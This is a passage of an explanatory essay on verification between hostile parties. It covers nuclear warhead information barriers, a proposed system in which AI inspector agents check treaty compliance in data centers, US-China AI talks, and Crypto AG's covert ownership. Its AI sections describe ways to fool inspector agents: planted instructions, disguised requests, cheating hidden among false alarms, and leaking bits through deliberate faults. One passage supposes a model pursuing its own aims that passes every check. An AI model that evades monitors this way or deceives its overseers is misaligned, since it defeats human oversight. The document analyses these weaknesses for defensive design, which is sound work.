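Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) compare an ideal information barrier to a trusted third party in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. But somebody has to build the actual barrier, so both sides need to check it. The host has to be sure that it won't leak the measurements, a check that arms control specialists call certification. The inspector has to be sure that its light reflects a real measurement, which they call authentication.

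An inspector who builds the box could hide a transmitter or memory in it, while a host who builds it could hide a switch. A host that also owns the weapon and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light", as a researcher puts it in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). Most projects have concluded that the host would supply the equipment. That makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely hard, particularly because the host won't let inspectors take apart a box that has just measured a warhead.

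American and Russian experts ran into this problem during the Trilateral Initiative, a joint program with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1996 to 2002. According to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), a barrier that US researchers built to support the initiative checked six properties and needed five computers. An earlier talk, *Vintage Computing for Trusted Radiation Measurements* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017), quotes a Russian weapons expert who watched a demonstration at a US laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

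The United States once certified an information barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors. But the visitors had no way to authenticate the barrier (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*).

Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest letting the inspector supply a box that the host uses once and keeps. The host makes the measurement inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals and commits to the result without revealing it. The host can then test the box to destruction, and releases the result only if it finds nothing wrong. The results could still leak a little information if the inspector had programmed the box to answer a different question from the agreed one.

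### What Britain and Norway found

Britain and Norway began the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without in 2007. They agreed on a design, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. The host could swap modules at the inspector's request, so that the inspector could take away the removed ones to examine.

Britain and Norway tested the prototype information barriers in June 2009, in an exercise with two invented countries. Norway played Torland, which was dismantling a nuclear weapon, and Britain played Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons and sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times, and it confirmed the material each time. They concluded with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole dismantlement process.

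The inspectors could not confirm that the object had been a bomb. The barrier's light turned green when it detected the right material, so a lump of that material alone would also have passed. The two governments call this the initialization problem and left it unsolved. It is the physical equivalent of a party entering false inputs, which Yao's protocol cannot prevent. The participants also only simulated the authentication and certification of the equipment during the exercise.

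In a second exercise in 2010, Britain played the host at its Atomic Weapons Establishment. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the project's later report, the host withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. Without that information, the Norwegian inspectors could not judge how well the seals would work or whether the host could deceive the detector.

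The engineers made more progress than the inspectors. They developed the information barrier so that it could test whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which distinguishes weapons-grade material, was above a threshold. In 2012, they tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version would be easier to check. In 2015, the British and Norwegian governments still described the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. The two countries are also allies, so building it together was easier for them than it would be for rivals.

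### A measurement that never contains the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston took a different approach that never records the secret. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She secretly puts equal numbers of marbles into two buckets, then empties one bag into each. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but he can't tell what that number was. To check that the buckets started out equal, he has Alice prepare ten pairs and inspects nine of them before she uses the tenth.

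*A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014) applies this to warheads, using neutrons as the marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits a grid of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. To hide the picture, the host secretly preloads the detectors with its negative.

In simulations that Glaser (2015) presented, every detector behind a genuine warhead should end up at about 5,000 counts. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 3,200 counts at one position. The host then preloads that detector with 1,800:

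| Object | Preload | Added by the measurement | The inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead | 1,800 | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| Fake | 1,800 | 2,900 | 4,700 |

Behind a thicker part, the warhead might add only 2,000 counts. The host would preload 3,000 there, and the inspector would again see 5,000. A genuine warhead therefore produces a uniform gray picture that the inspector could have predicted without any measurement.

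Neutron counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count. Here that is

√5,000 ≈ 71

so the fake falls short by 300 / 71, or about four standard deviations. A genuine warhead would do that less than once in 10,000 measurements.

The random variation in the counts must not reveal the secret number either. If the host set the preload to exactly 1,800 every time, all the variation would come from the 3,200 counts that the warhead adds, and an inspector who saw many results could infer the secret number from it. The host avoids this by preloading the detectors with real neutrons, so the preload varies too. The variances then add up to 1,800 + 3,200 = 5,000, the same as for a detector with no object in front of it.

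### Why the inspector chooses at random

A host that knew which detectors would go behind the fake could preload them with 2,100 counts, so that the fake's 2,900 would bring the total to 5,000. The host therefore has to offer two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly decides which set goes behind the fake and which goes behind a reference warhead known to be genuine. If the host prepares one honest set and one dishonest set, it has a 50% chance of getting the assignment it wants. With the opposite assignment, the fake gives 1,800 + 2,900 = 4,700 and the reference gives 2,100 + 3,200 = 5,300, instead of 5,000 each. The chance of the host going undetected five times in a row is 1/32, or about 3%.

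Testing many warheads together takes fewer rounds. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016), n is the number of objects, including one reference, and β is the chance that an object passes with the wrong preload. The host's chance of escaping detection is then at most

1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β = 0.1, this comes to 19%, and a second round with fresh detectors lowers it below 4%. The host does best by faking either one object or all nine that it can fake. Any number in between gives the inspector more ways to mix up the detectors.

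A host that cheats also risks revealing its secrets, because mismatched detectors show a picture of the difference between the two objects. The same can happen to an honest host that places a warhead slightly out of position. Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest that the host could commit to the results, then check for such mistakes before revealing them.

The protocol needs no encryption, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found don't affect it. But like every template test, it needs a reference warhead that the inspectors believe is real.

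### The laboratory test

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method at Princeton with an arrangement of aluminum and steel cubes instead of a warhead. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, so the tubes record neutrons without any electronics that someone could tamper with. The researchers used seven tubes and a target of about 1,200 bubbles per tube, and measured how far the results strayed from that target:

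T = Σ (N − N_max)² / (2N_max + N_ref)

N is the number of bubbles in a tube, N_max is the target, and N_ref is the number the genuine object would add. The denominator is the expected variance, including errors from calibration and from preparing the preloads. A genuine object should score about 7 on average.

| Object | T | Chance that a genuine object scores at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
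| Left and right swapped | 453 | practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method accepted the genuine object and clearly exposed three of the four fakes. The fourth, an aluminum cube, was borderline, because an inspector strict enough to reject it would also reject about one genuine object in 77. Using more neutrons would help, since the difference between two objects grows faster than the random variation. With a target of 1,200 instead of 5,000, the fake in the earlier example would fall about two standard deviations short rather than four.

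The experiment tested the principle with one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. The variance still depended on N_ref, so after many inspections it could have revealed something about the object. The host can reduce this effect by measuring its own warheads more often before it prepares the preloads.

### Electronics that both sides can check

Other researchers have kept the information barrier but made it simple enough for both sides to understand. Kütt and Glaser built one around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and hobbyists have mapped every one of them. Because the processor dates from the 1970s, it is implausible that anyone hid a back door in it for use in a future arms inspection. The computer takes two or three minutes to sort gamma rays into 12 energy bands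 and compare the totals with a template.

Glaser, Barak and colleagues added a punched card that holds the template. The inspectors see only the card's hash, a commitment like those described at the start. They first check the card against a trusted reference warhead. At each later inspection, the same hash shows that the host hasn't changed the template. The researchers tried the system on a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, and it passed all 100 measurements. If the host later decides to be more open, it can lay a mask over the card to reveal some of the numbers and hide the rest.

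A vintage computer still runs software that someone has to check. The information barrier developed by Kowitt and colleagues, at MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses no software. It consists of about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough to X-ray or test one by one. Only 15 of them carry the detector's raw signal.

Uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, strongly absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and the barrier uses this property. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the circuit can select an energy by counting only during an agreed interval. It counts neutrons that arrive 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse, at energies where uranium-235 absorbs many of them, and 95 to 105 microseconds after, at energies where it doesn't. The ratio of the first count to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

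Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium, the fake, gave 0.482, a difference of six standard deviations. The host also puts a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam, so the inspectors can at most work out the total for the foil and the warhead together. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) had already demonstrated this use of a foil.

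Depleted uranium is an easy fake to detect, and Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium or objects with the wrong shape. The neutron source was also unstable, so the main result uses only data from the two days when it was stable. Although the circuit is simple, it is still unclear whether the two sides can trust the detector, cables and power supply.

To guard against tampering, the inspectors could supply n copies of the equipment. The host would destroy all but two to examine them, and the inspection would use the remaining pair. If the inspectors had tampered with two copies, the chance that exactly those two survive would be

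2 / [n × (n − 1)]

or about 2% with ten copies. A single tampered copy would survive 20% of the time, however. If it leaked data without changing its readings, comparing it with the other survivor would not expose it.

Two other recent projects rely more on computing. Kowitt and colleagues mention a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with a zero-knowledge protocol. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that tracks declared warheads with cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, so a state can show it is keeping to a limit without revealing operational details. Inspectors would still need a way to check that a declared object is a warhead.

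No treaty has yet used an information barrier on a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues state that no country has attempted to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another. The reasons are partly political, since the treaties never required such verification. But Kütt and Glaser also found that in thirty years of research, no system had satisfied both the host and the inspector.

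### Who does the inspecting

Past treaties give some idea of whether rivals would rely on a neutral machine. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of 99 verification mechanisms from agreements between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that in two-party agreements, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 58 of 61 mechanisms. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

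About 47% of mechanisms in agreements among more than two parties used an institution such as the IAEA. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives two reasons: hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutions also ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which investigate a suspected violation.

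These figures suggest that two rivals will be reluctant to let a machine that neither controls carry out an inspection. They would probably be more willing to build a machine together and have their own inspectors use it as a tool with both sides in the room. Larger groups have more experience of relying on an outsider, so an institution might run the machine for them. However, intelligence services have taken control of institutions too, as a later section describes.

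The comparison has limits. Many of the bilateral mechanisms come from a few treaties between Washington and Moscow, so they don't represent 61 independent decisions. Those treaties also dealt mostly with missiles and bases, which inspectors could see for themselves. The host can't let inspectors look at a warhead, so a state that sends its own people still has to trust a machine.

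## AI inspectors for a treaty on computing power

A treaty on AI would raise the same problem in data centers. Inspectors can count buildings and perhaps chips, but those chips can run an approved chatbot one day and help train a forbidden model the next. To find out what the chips are doing, someone has to examine the data going in and out, which include customers' messages, business secrets and possibly military plans.

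Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how two hostile states could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI computing. MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper is a draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its mistakes. Cankaya's example rules would require countries to keep their models' written reasoning readable, report new models during training, use only approved models, and ban certain uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. A country's total computing reveals little about whether it keeps such rules, so Cankaya wants a record of every piece of AI work.

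The country that owns the data center is the prover, and the country that checks it is the verifier. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each would presumably be both. The design assumes that each government colludes with its own companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. It also assumes that the prover wants to cheat and that the verifier wants to steal the prover's secrets.

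### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose the prover's intelligence service uses an approved model to write messages for a covert influence campaign, which the treaty forbids. Cankaya considers this the hardest kind of violation to detect, because the model itself is legal. The first part of the process runs all the time:

1. The request enters a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips through an optical fiber, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a simple device that the verifier relies on, receives a copy of all this traffic.
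2. The tap divides the traffic into chunks and hashes each one. It can't tell which chunks belong to the request, since the fiber also carries other users' requests and ordinary file transfers.
3. Only the hashes leave the building. The prover sees the same hashes as the verifier and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

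The hashes act as commitments, so the prover can no longer alter its record of the request unnoticed. The check may come much later, and it covers only a random sample:

1. The verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed room at the prover's site.
2. The prover enters the matching plaintext and the settings under which the model ran.
3. Each side has its own computer in the room. Both computers hash the plaintext, compare the result with the recorded hashes, and piece together the request and the answer.
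4. Both re-run the request on the declared model to see whether it gives the same answer.
5. An inspector agent on each computer reads the request and the answer, and judges whether the treaty allows this use.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict goes to both countries. When nothing is wrong, it contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about. For the influence campaign, it would point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

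Cankaya recommends adding at least one more computer, which a third party trusts.

If the prover can't produce the plaintext, or the plaintext doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the model or its settings, or there may be a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the computers' results differ from each other, and in that case no verdict leaves the room.

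The re-run has to match the original exactly. This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On AI chips, the order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the model is spread over the chips, and how many requests they process together. Only the last of these changes during normal operation, so the prover has to log it.

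### How optical parts replace a shared chip

Thirty years of work on warhead inspection produced no electronic system that satisfied both sides, and the attacks on enclaves show that hostile states would have little reason to trust a chip maker's signature. Cankaya advises researchers to put very little effort into building a processor that two rivals could both trust. In one experiment, researchers sabotaged a chip without adding any circuits. They changed only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

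In Cankaya's design, each side relies only on its own computer. This creates a problem for the prover, because the verifier's computer reads its secrets and might try to send them home. The prover therefore wants to control the outgoing link. But then the verifier has to worry that the prover will change the verdict on its way out. Three optical arrangements address these worries:

- **Splitters** consist of glass fibers fused together so that light entering one fiber continues down two. Both countries then see the same signal. A splitter contains no logic that anyone could tamper with, and either side can inspect it under a microscope.
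- **One-way links** have a laser but no light sensor at one end, and a sensor but no laser at the other. The prover also watches for any light traveling in the wrong direction.
- **Relays** belong to the prover. They convert the outgoing light into an electrical signal and then into fresh light, sent in batches or at random times. This removes anything the verifier's computer may have hidden in the color or timing of the light. A splitter returns a copy of the fresh signal to the verifier's computer, which can check that the message is still the same.

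Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are far too complex to check. So each side uses a small, simple computer that it trusts and runs the heavy computation on an ordinary AI chip. The small computer doesn't send the chip the prover's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

The design still depends on people and physical security. Somebody has to monitor who enters the data center, guard the cables, and remove random parts for examination. Sensors check for radio signals and sounds that could carry data past the taps. Cankaya thinks these hidden channels at the data center only need to be kept below a few kilobits per second, since that is too slow for useful undeclared AI work. In the sealed room, a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter, but the room may only need to hold three racks of computers.

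The paper also describes a way to check that a machine has erased its data. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random noise, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. A machine that still held old data would lack room for all the noise and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing test over a network can tell one server's memory from another's.

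### Leaking secrets through deliberate faults

The verifier's computer can still be programmed to leak information by giving wrong verdicts. To reveal one bit of the prover's model weights, it gives the correct verdict if the bit is 0 and a wrong one if the bit is 1. A wrong verdict makes the computers disagree, so no verdict comes out, and the verifier can infer that the bit is 1. Repeating this could leak a whole encryption key, though about half of the checks would fail.

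Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate. That helps, but the limit would have to be very low, because the timing of the computer's faults can also carry information. If only one of 1,000 checks fails, which one it is can convey about ten bits, since 2^10 = 1,024.

### What the inspector agents have to judge

The computers can do some checks mechanically, such as comparing the prover's model with a list of approved models. But the treaty in Cankaya's example also requires checks that involve interpreting content, such as whether a model's answers are evidence of a forbidden use, or what kind of data it was trained on. The influence campaign might consist of thousands of friendly messages about local politics, none of which a keyword search would flag.

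Cankaya names three precedents for using AI to make such judgments:

- Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's model Claude. It reads a record of what a machine did and returns a verdict, its confidence and the evidence it relied on. In their demonstration, it used measurements such as power consumption and temperature to tell training from ordinary use and to estimate a model's size.
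- Anthropic's Clio analyzes how customers use Claude and shows staff only general summaries. It can catch coordinated misuse, but the company deliberately does not let it trigger automatic penalties.
- Agentic Witnessing lets a model read private files and answer questions about them with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It runs in an enclave, which Cankaya's design avoids.

Clio comes closest to spotting an influence campaign, but unlike Anthropic's customers, a state under inspection would control the data center and know exactly which software will inspect it. The state could test thousands of ways to disguise its requests, or hide instructions to the inspector agent in them. Cankaya lists resistance to such tricks as an open research question.

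Unlike Company C with its planted note, a prover that disguises its records has to fool future inspector agents as well as today's. The hashes remain valid for years, so the verifier can have old records checked again with better software for as long as the prover has to keep the plaintext. This is a strong deterrent, but it means the secrets stay in storage instead of being erased.

Cankaya leaves open which software the two computers would run, and the choice is awkward. If each side brings its own inspector agent, and each is wrong 5% of the time independently of the other, they disagree in

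2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

of cases, and no verdict comes out. An American and a Chinese model might also disagree systematically about what counts as covert influence. If both computers run the same model with the same settings, they will almost always agree, but then they also make the same mistakes. In that case the second computer protects against tampering with the hardware and adds nothing to the quality of the judgment. The two sides would also have to agree on a model that both can inspect, which brings back the open-weights dilemma.

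### The odds of catching a cheat

Checking everything would be too expensive, so the design relies on samples. Suppose the prover handles 5 million requests, of which 5,000 break the treaty, and the verifier checks a random 0.1% of them. Each violation has a 99.9% chance of staying out of the sample. If the samples are independent and the inspector agents recognize every violation they see, the chance of catching at least one is

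1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

More generally, if the verifier checks a share s of all requests, the agents recognize a share r of the violations they see, and there are v violations, the chance is

1 − (1 − s × r)^v

The result depends heavily on those assumptions:

| Situation, with 0.1% of requests checked | Chance of catching at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 5,000 violations, all recognizable | 99.3% |
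| 5,000 violations, agents recognize half | 91.8% |
| 5,000 violations, agents recognize one in ten | 39.3% |
| 500 violations, all recognizable | 39.4% |
| 5,000 violations packed into 50 blocks, and the verifier samples whole blocks | 4.9% |

The last row matters because the tap can't detect where a request begins or ends. In the simplest version, the verifier can only ask for long stretches of traffic, so a prover could run all its forbidden requests close together. The prover's list of which hashes belong to which request would let the verifier sample individual requests instead. The prover writes the list, but the computers in the sealed room can check it against the plaintext.

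Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center. If 3,000 random checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all requests break the rules. But in Cankaya's example of a big operator, whose 200,000 AI chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% would be 17 million requests. A campaign of 5,000 requests would have less than a 0.1% chance of showing up among 3,000 checks. To raise that chance to 99.3%, the verifier would have to check 17 million requests a day. If a re-run takes as much computing as the original, each computer in the sealed room would need about 200 chips. This seems to fit Cankaya's goal that the whole system cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. But Cankaya's software for reproducing the rounding is a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

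A later version could replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, so that the verifier's computers would never handle the plaintext. The paper cites a system called zkLLM, which takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a text of 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, 100 of the operator's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were in violation. To cover forbidden uses, though, the proofs would have to include the inspector agent's reading of each request as well as the model's answer. No one has yet worked out how to reproduce the chips' exact rounding inside such a proof, either.

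### Why one failure might be enough

Cankaya's case for sampling rests on a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell of a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

A covert adversary has to succeed every time because a single failure exposes it, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying until something works. To deter a covert adversary when the chance of detection is 99.3%, the loss from being caught has to be only slightly larger than the gain from cheating. At 39.3%, the loss has to be more than two and a half times the gain.

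The argument is convincing for violations with limited benefits, such as an influence campaign. It is weaker if a state believes a secret AI program would give it a decisive military advantage, because the other side may have no penalty large enough to outweigh it. A state can also rehearse attacks in private on a replica of the whole system until one works reliably. Cankaya acknowledges this but replies that the attack would have to get past every layer of defense at once, each time the state uses it.

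### False alarms

The verifier also can't tell from an alarm what caused it. A hash may fail to match because the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or there was a bug. Cankaya writes that the treaty will soon collapse if the verifier treats every error as a violation. But if the verifier gets used to dismissing errors, the prover can cheat and blame a malfunction. The paper recommends tests beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like. It also recommends an agreed procedure for disclosing more and more information until both sides can tell errors from cheating, but doesn't specify the procedure.

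Cankaya also posted the draft on the forum LessWrong, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, and commenters saw inspector agents as the weak point. One argued that a cheat wouldn't need to avoid the samples, because it could hide among the false alarms once they had led the verifier to ignore warnings.

In the example of 5 million requests, the verifier checks 5,000, and about five of those are real violations. Suppose the inspector agents recognize all five but also wrongly flag 1% of the legitimate requests, producing about 50 false alarms. Only one alarm in eleven is then genuine. An honest prover would also cause about 50 alarms, give or take seven, so a total of 55 doesn't prove that the prover broke the rules. Real violations would outnumber false alarms only if the agents wrongly flagged fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000.

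Cankaya replied to several of the commenters' other doubts, but not to this one. The paper partly leaves the matter to politicians, but that is not enough, because the inspector agents' rate of false alarms limits what any procedure can establish. People from both countries, or from a third, could read every flagged request. Fifty-five requests would be manageable, but about 50 of them would be innocent customers' messages or harmless government work, and the prover would have to accept that foreigners might see them.

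### Exact replay and hidden data centers

Other commenters doubted that exact re-runs were practical. One wrote that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would stop the re-run from matching the original, and that the effort would push both honest and forbidden work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are normal when people use a finished model, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's code for its V4 model already gives identical results however many requests it processes together. The commenter accepted this for finished models but not for training. Cankaya, who had already called verifying training a "different beast", suggests starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards.

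Training spread across several data centers is even harder to verify, because the links between them carry so much data. Cankaya suggests that the verifier could sample these links at random, without the prover knowing which link is being sampled or when. But Cankaya expects future data centers to be large enough that most training will take place within a single data center.

A more serious gap is that taps monitor only the data centers where they are installed. One commenter wrote that both sides would at least need a reliable way to track chips, since a government could build a data center without the verifier knowing. Cankaya agreed that this is very important but called it a separate and mostly political problem. The paper on the tap itself, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues' *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), has a similar limit. An earlier version,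 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), states that preventing undeclared computing is fully outside its scope. Under a treaty with no other controls, a government that wanted to cheat would do best to build a secret data center rather than cheat at a monitored one.

A commenter also asked about a case where the prover is honest but its AI model isn't. A model pursuing its own aims could produce traffic that passes every technical check, and the threat of a diplomatic penalty might not deter it. The inspector agents might notice something odd in its answers, but the system wasn't designed for this case.

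### What other surveys favor

Several surveys from 2025 cover a wider range of methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes combines special-purpose monitoring hardware in existing data centers with a separate data center that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing the inputs. This differs from Cankaya's design mainly in that both sides would have to trust the separate data center, whereas in the sealed room each trusts only its own computer.

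Cankaya also wants the system to use parts that companies can already buy and to take weeks or months to install, not years. That timeline is a design requirement rather than a forecast, and the Oxford estimate seems more realistic because so many components are still untested.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues place less weight on any single method. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, ranging from security features in the chips and monitoring devices attached to them to methods that depend on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. A whistleblower could reveal a secret data center, which a network tap cannot do. They caution that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested. MIRI's 2025 survey treats finding the chips as a goal in itself and argues that physical inspections can often stand in for technology that isn't ready. These two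 surveys fill the largest gap in Cankaya's design, so a treaty would probably need both approaches.

One of the LessWrong commenters would start with a much cruder system. Cloud companies already collect data on power and chip use, and software could sort that data into training, ordinary use and "potentially training". The last label would not prove anything, but it would trigger an inspection. This system could be running much sooner and could help find large training runs, but it would not detect an approved model writing propaganda.

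### What exists so far

Nobody has built the whole system. The parts are at very different stages:

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use. Frankfurt's stock exchange operator installed 60 devices to record its traffic. Cankaya knows of no commercial version with the simple, fixed hashing circuits that the design needs. |
| Removing hidden signals from network traffic | Researchers at Rice University built a device around a programmable switch. Nobody has made the tamper-resistant version that a treaty would need. |
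| Exact re-runs | Cankaya reproduced the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in software. |
| Checking that memory is empty | The engineering company Amodo Design has run first experiments. |
| Inspector agents | Hausenloy and Li's demonstration sorts types of computing work but doesn't judge what the work is for. |

No one has yet tried to defeat these parts working together, as a hostile state would. In *If you can't trust, then verify*, an introduction to the idea for general readers, Cankaya reminds readers that this is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work.

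### The official talks in late 2026

Governments have not asked for such a system yet. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

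The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US agenda for the next round, in November, included sharing methods for testing models. Shared methods could eventually help with verification, since two countries that want to approve models need tests they both accept. In EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggested that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hold it back.

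Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention inspections or any other way to verify this. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work in practice. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

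Singapore's proposed pilot concerns incident reports, not inspections. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that inspectors could check now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes into training.

The military pledge would be a poor first test for Cankaya's design. A tap at a data center could record that a model had recommended a strike, but a commander would approve or reject the strike elsewhere, perhaps on a ship or in a bunker with no tap. The Oxford survey predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. A rule allowing both countries to release only models that have passed an agreed test would suit the design much better, because the computers in the sealed room could check each model against a list.

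## Intermediaries taken over by intelligence services: Crypto AG and UNSCOM

Each country brings its own computer to Cankaya's sealed room because it trusts nobody else's. During the Cold War, many governments could not build good cipher machines, so they bought them from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. The machines processed customers' secrets, much as an enclave would, though Crypto AG did not receive those secrets. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. In the 1990s, US intelligence also used UNSCOM, the United Nations weapons inspectorate in Iraq, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

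### Who owned Crypto AG

Proof of the ownership became public in February 2020, after The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained a 96-page CIA history of the operation and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officials. *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) draws on these documents, and the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the same investigation. Neither government disputed that the documents were genuine. People from the agencies that ran the operation wrote them, so the figures for its success may be inflated.

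Crypto AG's founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, agreed in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1970 he sold the company to the CIA and the BND for 25 million Swiss francs, then about $5.75 million. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, written by two Dutch specialists who advised the journalists, explains how the agencies hid the purchase. A holding company in Liechtenstein owned Crypto AG and issued bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the paper, so no register names the owner. The law firm that managed the holding company thought it was acting for a German trust company, which thought it was acting for the German government's property office. The property office was acting for the BND, which passed half of the shares to the CIA. If anyone asked too many questions, Siemens, which advised Crypto AG, could pretend to be the owner.

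The company had customers in more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to the Post's investigation. University of Warwick historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring give a lower figure of more than 60 in *Operation Rubicon*. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it. The customers paid for their own surveillance, and the two agencies shared the profits.

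### How weakened machines passed the customers' checks

A cipher machine of this kind generates a long series of seemingly random numbers, the key, and combines it with the message. The series must not repeat. Suppose a machine converts each letter to a number and adds a key number to it. If it uses the key number 17 for two letters, numbered 8 and 5, it sends 25 and 22. An eavesdropper who subtracts 22 from 25 gets 3, the difference between the original letters, without knowing the key. With enough of these differences, the eavesdropper can work out the original text.

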